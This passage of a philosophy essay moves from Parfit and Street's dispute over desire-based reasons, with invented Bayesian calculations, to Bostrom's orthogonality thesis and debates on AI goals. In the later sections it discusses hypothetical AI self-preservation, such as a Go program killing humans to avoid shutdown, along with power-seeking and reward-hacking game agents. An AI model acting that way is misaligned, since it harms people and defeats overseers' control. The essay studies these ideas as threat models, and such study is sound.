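A counterexample counts against a theory on the first test, but the theory may still do best overall. Weatherson adds that many people give less weight to fantastic cases. He also thinks a counterexample does less damage if we can explain why we have the mistaken intuition. In *Explaining Away Intuitions*, Ichikawa argues that this is harder to do and less important than philosophers have sometimes thought.

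The simple desire-based theory does well on these tests. It gives the right verdict on matters of taste and on most of what ordinary people do. It explains all reasons by a single source, desires, which we need in psychology anyway. Objectivists have to say which things are worth wanting and then make room for taste, and Sobel has to add a principle about future reasons whose exceptions he hasn't worked out. It also helps the simple theory that its least plausible verdicts concern agents as unusual as a man who doesn't care about his pain on future Tuesdays and a torturer whose values are perfectly coherent.

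Simplicity isn't enough to justify a theory, though, since the simplest theory of reasons is nihilism. Weatherson would reject nihilism because he thinks a theory can reform our intuitions but can't overthrow nearly all of them. He is also cautious about his own example, saying it is possible but perhaps unlikely that the justified-true-belief theory is good enough to survive Gettier's cases.

Weatherson's defence of the theory depends on a view about meaning that he takes from David Lewis. On this view, a word stands for whatever best combines fitting how people use the word with marking a real similarity between things. Weatherson thinks people who called whales fish were saying something false even then, because whales lack the real similarities shared by most of the things they called fish. A subjectivist could argue that "reason" likewise stands for a simple relation between acts and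 desires, even though we sometimes use it differently. But Parfit also thinks "reason" stands for something simple, the relation of counting in favour, which he thinks no one can analyse further. The subjectivist would have to show that Parfit's relation is less suitable than hers, and the whale example doesn't show that.

Weatherson also describes a more damaging kind of counterexample. Peter Klein suggested to him that Gettier's cases show that "justified true belief" covers two rather different things. In some beliefs, the truth is connected with the justification, while others just happen to be both justified and true. If so, the theory groups things that don't belong together and loses much of its claim to simplicity.

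The agony case also exposes a gap in the simple theory, which has to explain why the man's aversion to the pain counts on Tuesday but not on Sunday. Williams's view that reasons must be able to motivate would explain this, but a subjectivist who starts from matters of taste, as Sobel does, can't readily give that answer. The Caligula case exposes no such gap. The theory treats his love of torture exactly as it treats someone else's love of chocolate, and the objection is that it shouldn't.

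### Persuading oneself and persuading other people

A philosopher can use a counterexample as evidence for herself or as an argument against someone else. If a theory implies something that seems false to her after careful thought, she has some reason to doubt the theory, whether or not anybody agrees with her. The counterexample works as an argument against someone else only if that person accepts, or is open to accepting, that the implication is false. Parfit's case works better as evidence than as an argument. He can reasonably reject subjectivism because of it, but he can't use it to persuade Street, who doesn't accept that the implication is false.

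Having an intuition is different from believing it. Weatherson points out that one of Gottlob Frege's logical axioms still seems true to people who know that it leads to a contradiction. Similarly, the Tuesday man's choice seems irrational to many people who accept their theory's verdict that it isn't. Parfit can properly ask them why they trust the theory more than the intuition, since he and they both have the intuition as evidence and disagree about its strength. But if a subjectivist finds nothing odd about the choice, Parfit can tell her only that it seems irrational to him and to most other people.

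Philosophers disagree about this in Moore's case too. McPherson reports that Kelly thinks Moore's arguments give sceptics a reason to abandon scepticism, while James Pryor thinks they can help justify our belief in the external world but are ineffective against the sceptic. Pryor's description fits the agony argument well. Someone who lacks the intuition still has some reason to listen, because it would be conceited to assume her judgment is better than nearly everyone else's. But their agreement gives her little reason to listen if evolution would have produced it anyway.

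### An illustrative calculation

A rough calculation makes it easier to see what the disagreement depends on. The numbers are invented, and nobody could look up the real ones. Robert Cummins observed that people could check Galileo's telescope by pointing it at distant mountains on earth and then going to look at them, but we can't check intuitions in this way. (Ernest Sosa replied that we can't check perception as a whole either.)

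Suppose a reader gives subjectivism, the simple desire-based theory, a probability of 0.6 before she considers any strange agents. She thinks that if subjectivism is false, the probability that she would have a certain intuition against it is 0.95. If there is a good debunking explanation of the intuition, the probability that she would have it even if subjectivism is true might be 0.8. The probability that subjectivism is true and she has the intuition is then 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the probability that it is false and she has the intuition is 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38. Since she does have the intuition, her probability for subjectivism should fall only slightly, to 0.48 ÷ (0.48 + 0.38), or about 0.56.

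She might think she would have only a 0.1 chance of having the intuition if subjectivism were true. The first product would then be 0.06, and her degree of belief in subjectivism would fall to about 0.14. She would need about thirteen independent intuitions of the weaker kind to get the same effect.

Five independent intuitions at 0.8 would lower her belief to about 0.39. So a philosopher who accepts one odd verdict after another, noting each time how little it lowers her belief, may end up with a theory that she should think is probably false. But if all five intuitions have the same source, so that anyone who had one would have the others, they count as one and her belief stays at 0.56. Our reactions to the five agents are probably somewhere in between. Suffering may account for our reactions to the Tuesday man, the indifferent man and Caligula, while the waste of a life may account for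 our reactions to the anorexic and the grass-counter. If these two sources are independent, her belief falls to about 0.52. Reading the cases together may also make the reactions less independent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one study found that even professional philosophers' judgments varied with the order and wording of the cases, and that reflection and expertise didn't reduce the effect.

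The result also depends on where the reader starts:

| Belief in subjectivism beforehand | After one intuition at 0.8 | After five independent intuitions at 0.8 | After one intuition at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.67 |

Bullet-biting can therefore be reasonable for two reasons. The bullet-biter may think that we would probably have the intuition whether or not it was true, or she may have such good independent evidence for her theory that even a strong intuition doesn't outweigh it. The bottom row shows a reader who still thinks subjectivism is more likely than not after considering one of the stronger intuitions. But she needs good evidence to start at 0.95, and it is hard to see how the chocolate ice cream example could provide it, because objectivists can also explain why a person should choose the flavour she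 will enjoy.

Parfit's confidence is reasonable if the intuition would be very unlikely were the simple theory true. If the reader puts that chance at 0.01, her confidence in the theory falls from 0.6 to about 0.02. Parfit's best reason for so low a number is that the claim about agony still seems obvious after long and careful reflection. This is a good reason only to the extent that reflection removes mistakes of this kind, and Street would deny that it removes mistakes caused by evolution.

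A defender of the intuition could object to weighing it against the theory at all. He doesn't infer that agony matters from the fact that it seems to him to matter, just as Moore doesn't infer that he is holding a pencil from a feeling of certainty. If his evidence is simply that the indifferent man has a reason to avoid agony, then any theory that denies this is false, and there is nothing to weigh. This may be a fair description of his position if he does know that the man has a reason. But someone who accepts the odd verdict could equally say that her evidence includes the fact that all reasons come from present desires. Weighing the two is useful for a reader who hasn't yet decided which of them knows what they claim to know.

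Two careful people may move in opposite directions after considering the same case. Suppose another reader also starts with a credence of 0.6 in subjectivism and accepts the same chances of having the intuition, 0.8 if subjectivism is true and 0.95 if it is false. If she finds after reflection that she doesn't have the intuition, her credence should rise to about 0.86, because her chance of lacking it was 0.2 if subjectivism is true and only 0.05 if it is false. If she then learns that nearly everyone else has the intuition, her credence should fall again, by an amount that depends on whether their intuitions share a source.

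### Why agony weighs more

The indifferent man should count more strongly against the simple theory than Caligula or the grass-counter does, because he is less far-fetched and our reaction to him owes little to moral horror, his resemblance to ill people or the way we talk about weak reasons.

Sobel shares the intuition, which is another sign that it is strong. He would like subjectivism to be true, and denying that the man has a reason would have saved him a good deal of work. A philosopher's reluctant agreement is better evidence than agreement from someone whose theory the intuition supports.

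I'm not confident that the chance of having the intuition is as low as 0.1, because the evolutionary explanation does apply to this case. A reader who finds that explanation fairly persuasive might choose 0.5, and her belief in the simple theory would then fall from 0.6 to about 0.44. That is still a much larger drop than an intuition at 0.8 would cause.

Caligula's case seems closer to 0.8, since evolution and moral horror would incline even a subjectivist to think he has a reason to stop, whether or not he does.

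The grass-counter is also weak evidence, but for a different reason. Evolution doesn't explain our reaction to her especially well, but the reaction isn't very firm, and objectivists needn't share it. Some of them think enjoyment is worth having wherever it comes from, and she may enjoy counting. So even if subjectivism is false, the chance that a reader would feel sure she is wasting her time might be only 0.7. If the chance is 0.6 when subjectivism is true, the reader's belief in subjectivism again falls only to about 0.56, because the two chances are so close.

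The agony case counts against only the simple theory, however, because Sobel's amended theory predicts the intuition as well as objectivism does. Suppose the reader initially divided her remaining 0.4 into 0.3 for objectivism and 0.1 for Sobel's theory. If the agony intuition has a probability of 0.1 on the simple theory and 0.95 on each of the others, her belief in the simple theory falls to 0.14, while objectivism rises to about 0.65 and Sobel's theory to about 0.22. She still thinks objectivism is three times as likely as Sobel's theory. To choose between those two, she has to look at cases on which they disagree, such as Caligula, the grass-counter and the thief who will never feel guilty, but her intuitions about these are easier to explain away.

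## What either verdict would show about intelligence and final goals

Neither verdict on the strange agents supports a conclusion about the orthogonality thesis without further premises, and the agents themselves supply hardly any of them. Someone persuaded by the agony case that some aims are irrational may reject the thesis, but it does not follow from the irrationality of those aims that no very intelligent being could keep them. Street's view that no aim is a mistake for every possible agent does not establish the thesis either, or show that intelligent beings will want all sorts of things.

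### What the thesis says

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." On his view, nearly every combination of the two is a possible agent. His examples include machines that want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, to calculate digits of pi forever, or to make as many paperclips as possible. The sand-counting machine closely resembles Rawls's grass-counter.

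Bostrom says "more or less any" goal because he allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. These exceptions don't depend on whether the goal is worth having.

He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and the thesis is plausible on that definition. A chess program searches through sequences of moves for the ones that score best. If its programmers reversed the scores, the same search would find good ways to lose.

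Bostrom avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers mean more by it than intelligence. He illustrates the difference by quoting Parfit's description of the Tuesday man, but takes no stand on whether the man is irrational. He needs only the claim that the man is "not necessarily unintelligent". The man could be an excellent planner and still be insensitive to what Parfit would call objective reasons, so the orthogonality thesis can be true even if Parfit is right that the man is irrational.

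Parfit's argument against subjectivism even depends on something close to the thesis. Its counterexample is a man who knows what his agony will be like, deliberates ideally, and still doesn't care that it is coming. If reasoning well were enough to make anyone care, such a man would be impossible and the argument would lose its counterexample.

### From irrational goals to impossible ones

To get from Parfit's verdict to the denial of the thesis, one needs an argument like this:

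1. Irrationality: some final goals are irrational to hold, whatever the agent wants.
2. Recognition: a sufficiently intelligent agent would recognise that these goals are irrational.
3. Revision: an agent that recognised this would give them up.
4. So no sufficiently intelligent agent would keep such goals.

Because Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about more or less any final goal, the argument against it also has to rule out many goals. Bostrom could concede that no highly intelligent agent would be indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, and his thesis would barely change.

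Parfit's intuitions support only Irrationality in the argument, and they support it better for some goals than for others. The intuition that is hardest to explain away concerns someone who will suffer agony himself. A machine that wants only paperclips may never suffer, so it is more like the grass-counter, about whom people are much less sure. If it kills people to get the metal, it is more like Caligula, and moral horror may account for much of our reaction. On Sobel's amended theory, the Tuesday man acts against his reasons but the paperclip machine needn't, because what it does now won't frustrate any later concern of its own. The best evidence for Irrationality therefore concerns goals that hardly matter to the dispute over the thesis.

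Parfit gives Recognition a little support, since he compares truths about reasons with truths of mathematics, and we would expect a more intelligent being to be better at mathematics. But his Convergence Claim covers only actual people. He allows that other possible beings could reason perfectly and have quite different values, so he can't hold that perfect reasoning always leads to recognition. It may seem to do so because the intelligent people we know mostly share our concerns. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe an unspoken assumption that AI systems which perform better will also be more moral, which may influence philosophers too.

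The claim that agents will revise goals they judge irrational needs its own support, because Parfit, unlike Williams, separates normative reasons from motivating force. On his view, an agent's judgment that a goal is irrational implies nothing about what the agent will do. People who know they ought to see a dentist, for example, may put it off for months. Parfit can say that an agent who recognises decisive reasons and isn't moved is failing to respond to them, but this is a criticism of the agent, not a prediction about it.

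As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a reader gives Irrationality a probability of 0.5, Recognition 0.6 if Irrationality is true, and Revision 0.3 if both are true. The chance that all three premises are true is then 0.09. If thinking about agony raises her confidence in Irrationality to 0.95, that chance rises only to about 0.17. An argument that raised Revision to 0.9 would instead bring the chance to 0.27, but a story about a strange man's preferences is unlikely to do that.

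If the Kantian arguments about Caligula worked, coherence alone would rule out some goals. It is easier to believe that a very intelligent agent would be coherent than that it would be sensitive to the kind of reasons Parfit describes.

### Whether recognising a reason moves anyone

Strong moral internalism holds that, by definition, anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is motivated to do it. Suppose there are objective moral truths, and that a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human at almost everything, would know them. Strong internalism then seems to guarantee that it would be motivated to act on them.

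Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, thinks that this misunderstands internalism. Consider an amoralist, who writes good papers on ethics, gives other people sound advice, and feels no pull to behave well himself. Strong internalists accept that such a person could exist, but they say that his moral judgments aren't genuine, because he lacks the motivation that genuine ones require. Similarly, if a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, strong internalism implies only that it didn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong, which, Dung remarks, isn't comforting.

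Internalism makes Revision true but Recognition harder to establish. If nobody counts as recognising that a goal is irrational until the recognition moves her, then Revision holds more or less by definition. But Recognition then becomes the claim that enough intelligence will give an agent the right motives, which is what needed proving. Gibbard's expressivism has the same effect. Judging that stopping is the thing to do already settles whether to stop, so Revision is nearly automatic. But his coherent Caligula never reaches that judgment, so intelligence doesn't guarantee recognition.

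Many internalists hold only the weaker view that a moral judgment motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither. Dung also reports that in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, about 65 per cent of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism, slightly fewer than favoured externalism. If the two views were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both. The true share is probably lower, since Dung says that realists are clearly more likely than others to reject internalism.

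Bostrom expected such objections. He says the orthogonality thesis draws support from Hume's view that beliefs can't motivate without a desire, but doesn't presuppose it. Even if a belief about what is good could move an agent by itself, the agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override it. A highly intelligent agent might also never acquire such beliefs, or might be built so differently from us that it had nothing corresponding to beliefs or desires.

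### The four combinations

Whether the thesis survives depends both on whether any goals are irrational and on what we mean by intelligence:

| | Intelligence is skill at prediction, planning and finding means | Intelligence also includes responding to reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Some final goals are irrational for any agent (Parfit) | The thesis can be true. The Tuesday man may be both intelligent and irrational. | The thesis is false of those goals. An agent that kept one would not count as fully intelligent, however well it planned. |
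| No final goal is irrational for every agent (Street) | The thesis can be true. The Tuesday man may be intelligent, and need not be making a mistake. | The thesis can be true. Responding to reasons means following one's own values, and these could be almost anything. |

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. It is in trouble only for highly intelligent agents with strange goals, and there the dispute is mostly about the word "intelligent". Suppose a machine plans better than any human, wants only paperclips, and ignores every reason to want something else. We could refuse to call it intelligent, but it would be just as possible and just as good at getting metal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning because he wants to know what different kinds of system would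 do.

*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) rejects what it calls the "intelligence-completeness thesis", the view that being wise about goals only takes more intelligence. It treats wisdom as a separate capacity that decides whether a goal is worth pursuing. But part of its case is that if intelligence implied wisdom, the orthogonality thesis would be false, and that will hardly persuade someone who doubts orthogonality.

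### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that defenders of the thesis can't just choose the thinner notion of intelligence. They criticize a common argument that AI threatens humanity's survival. On this argument, we may build a superintelligent system and lose control of it, and since any level of intelligence can go with any goal, the system might have a disastrous goal. Müller and Cannon accept the claim about goals if intelligence means skill at finding means. But they think that people who imagine a system escaping human control have in mind general intelligence like ours, only greater, and that a being with such intelligence could reflect on its goals.

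Müller and Cannon imagine an improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. Defenders of the argument expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all human beings would improve its chances, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. A program that thinks about its electricity supply is already reasoning about things outside the game, and they see no reason why it should stop there.

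Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program can consider any thought that we can, but needn't accept it. Greater intelligence, for example, makes an agent less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go" when the program uses it, the program will correctly reject the idea that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal. This is close to Street's view that an agent's own standpoint settles what counts as better for it. Parfit would say that the program can also ask what it has reason to do, and that the answer doesn't depend on its goal.

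Häggström takes this possibility seriously, though he writes about morality and not about reasons in general. He says that objective morality could be relied on to reform a paperclip machine only if there are moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them compels it to act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order, and it corresponds closely to Irrationality, Recognition and Revision. He is sceptical of it but admits that if it were true, most of his reply would fail. He has told critics that if a machine gave up paperclips for the sake of ecosystems after reflecting on what is really worthwhile, then paperclips were never its final goal. He now concedes that this answer assumes stable final goals are possible, which is part of what his critics deny.

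Reflection on goals may also leave them unchanged. Suppose that the paperclip machine asks whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal. Häggström points out that it can judge this only by how many paperclips would result, and by that standard its present goal is nearly always better. The machine would change its goal in special circumstances, for instance if a more powerful machine promised it 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips for adopting the new goal and threatened to destroy every paperclip it could find otherwise. Dung argues similarly that a superintelligence might be able to reconsider its goal but have no motive to change it.

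Müller and Cannon can point out that a person brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could think about it and stop. But she would probably also be bored and lonely, so she would have other concerns to appeal to. Her case doesn't show that reasoning would have changed her if she had cared about nothing else. On the other side, Dung says that his defence relies on the claim that a thing can motivate a superintelligence only by serving goals it already has. This is much like Hume's view of motivation, and people who think that recognising a reason can create a new motive will reject it.

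Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue against the idea that agents have to protect their goals to be good at achieving them. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Means-rationality requires an agent to pursue the goals it has. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it can stop pursuing that goal without violating this requirement.

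This seems right about an agent whose goal simply changes. It is less clearly right about an agent that does something now because it expects this to remove the goal later, since that agent is working against a goal it still has. The Tuesday man who changes at midnight sees this on Sunday, when he tells the surgeon to ignore his calls. Even if Southan and colleagues are right in every case, their argument would show only that an agent could give up a goal without reasoning badly about means. That removes one obstacle to Revision, which also requires that recognising the goal as irrational would make the agent give it up.

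### Shared goals without shared reasons

If Street is right, Irrationality is false, at least for goals that cohere with everything else the agent values, and the argument against the thesis fails at its first step. Intelligent beings might still want similar things, because whatever produces these beings might tend to give them similar goals.

Street's evolutionary account of human values is an example, since other creatures that evolved under similar pressures might well share some of our attitudes. Bostrom similarly says he wouldn't be surprised if aliens cared about food, injury, predators and their offspring, but he thinks an artificial mind needn't care about any of these.

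*Against Coercion* (2026) considers two ways an AI system might come to share our values without anyone imposing them. It might discover objective moral truths, if there are any, or it might adopt the values that evolved in human beings as part of its own outlook. Street could accept only the second possibility. Whether an AI system would adopt those values is a causal question, and the intuition about agony doesn't help answer it.

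*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that separating intelligence from values is unrealistic. On its account, perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs, and intelligence of this kind comes with values built in. This is persuasive about organisms, but it shows only that intelligence that arose in this way came with certain values. It doesn't show that intelligence can't arise in another way.

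Goals that converge for causal reasons needn't be goals that anyone would welcome. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 forum post, defends the philosopher Nick Land's view that selection has a direction, and that seeking resources and preserving oneself are more than means to other ends. If selection left only agents with these goals, the world would contain much less variety than the graph allows, but it might be no safer for us than a world with a paperclip machine. The post also mentions Jessica Taylor's milder view that minds don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay the same. On that view, an agent's goals would shift as it became more intelligent, but not necessarily towards ours.

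Häggström, following a suggestion by the philosopher Stuart Armstrong, describes an agent's changing goals as a path through a space of goals, which may eventually settle at one point. The agent could settle on almost any goal if the orthogonality thesis is right, but only on the goal that morality prescribes if the Tall Order is right. There could also be a few dozen stable goals, with the agent's starting goal determining which one it reached. In that case the practical question would be which goal to give it at the start.

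### Possible agents and likely agents

Much of the disagreement comes from people mistaking a claim about what is possible for a claim about what is likely. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes writers for defending the modest claim that an intelligent AI could have terrible goals and then proceeding as if they had shown that it probably would. Bostrom is careful about this in a footnote, where he says that the thesis makes most combinations of intelligence and goals logically possible but doesn't make it easy to give a superintelligence any particular goal. But in the same paper he also writes that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal like counting sand than one with human-like values. The thesis doesn't support this separate claim, which he made before developers began to train AI systems on enormous amounts of human writing.

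Other statements of the thesis are stronger or weaker than his. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are physically as well as logically possible. His examples include AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that nobody could build. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes the weaker claim that being very good at means-ends reasoning doesn't guarantee that a system will have any particular final goal. For many purposes this is enough. If it is true, we can't stop worrying about an AI's goals just because the AI is very intelligent.

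Evidence about existing systems can't refute a claim about what is possible. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which uses 783 works of science fiction to study how robots and AI systems decide what to do, presents its data as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis. It argues that systems approaching general intelligence seem to acquire common sense along the way, which makes the paperclip story unlikely. That may be true, but the thesis implies only that a paperclip machine could exist. Giving sensible answers about what a robot should do is also different from wanting to do it, as the amoralist shows.

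Dung reports a better argument about likelihood, from Peter Railton. Psychopaths have cognitive deficits as well as moral ones, which suggests that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. If so, a generally intelligent system would probably acquire moral abilities too, and these might be hard to remove without damaging the rest. Railton doesn't claim that a superintelligence without morality is impossible. Dung answers that moral abilities aren't goals, and that a system could be an excellent judge of what it ought to do and not care. This answer is good if psychopaths lack only concern for other people, but weaker if that concern is part of how ordinary people learn about the world.

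On the other side, Dung appeals to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to do whatever earns a numerical reward. Designers can choose almost any reward, and the system becomes good at getting it. Some video game programs have learned to circle forever, collecting points, instead of playing the game as intended. Dung concludes that skill and goal vary independently in current systems. He treats the reward as the system's goal, but a system might instead learn another goal that happened to earn the same reward during training. That would make its goal harder to predict, but it wouldn't tie the goal to intelligence.

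### What the intuitions leave open

The experiments that Dung cites mostly concern narrow skills. He leaves open whether a system could learn to solve a wide range of difficult real-world problems if its designers rewarded it for something trivial. Some limits already exist, since a system that is hardly ever rewarded has too little to learn from. If broad competence turned out to require rewards of a particular kind, the goals of very capable systems would be limited too. This limit would come from how the systems learn, and it would hold even if they never recognised that any goal was irrational.

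Researchers could study this directly by giving several systems the same resources, training each on a different reward, some trivial and some rich, and testing them all on the same broad set of unfamiliar tasks. If the systems with trivial rewards consistently did worse, that would be evidence against the thesis as a guide to what people are likely to build. Researchers could also investigate Revision in systems that give good answers about which goals are worth pursuing, by checking whether those answers affect what the systems go on to pursue. Parfit and Street could accept the same findings even if they disagreed completely about the Tuesday man.

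It is also unclear how much danger would follow if the thesis were true. The usual worry is that an agent with almost any final goal would find it useful to gain power and resources. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, grants that there may be no limits on the goals of intelligent agents, but argues that the frightening conclusions don't follow without a satisfactory account of what it means for an act to promote a goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* also says that nobody has yet given a satisfactory general statement of this claim about power, or a formal argument for it.

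The dispute between Parfit and Street matters more for which goals people ought to give an AI system than for which goals it could have. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue that evolutionary debunking arguments make it harder even to say what would make a system's values the right ones. If Parfit is right, designers could give a machine values that everyone approved of and still be mistaken, whereas if Street is right, they could be mistaken only by their own standards or those of the other people whose values were at stake.
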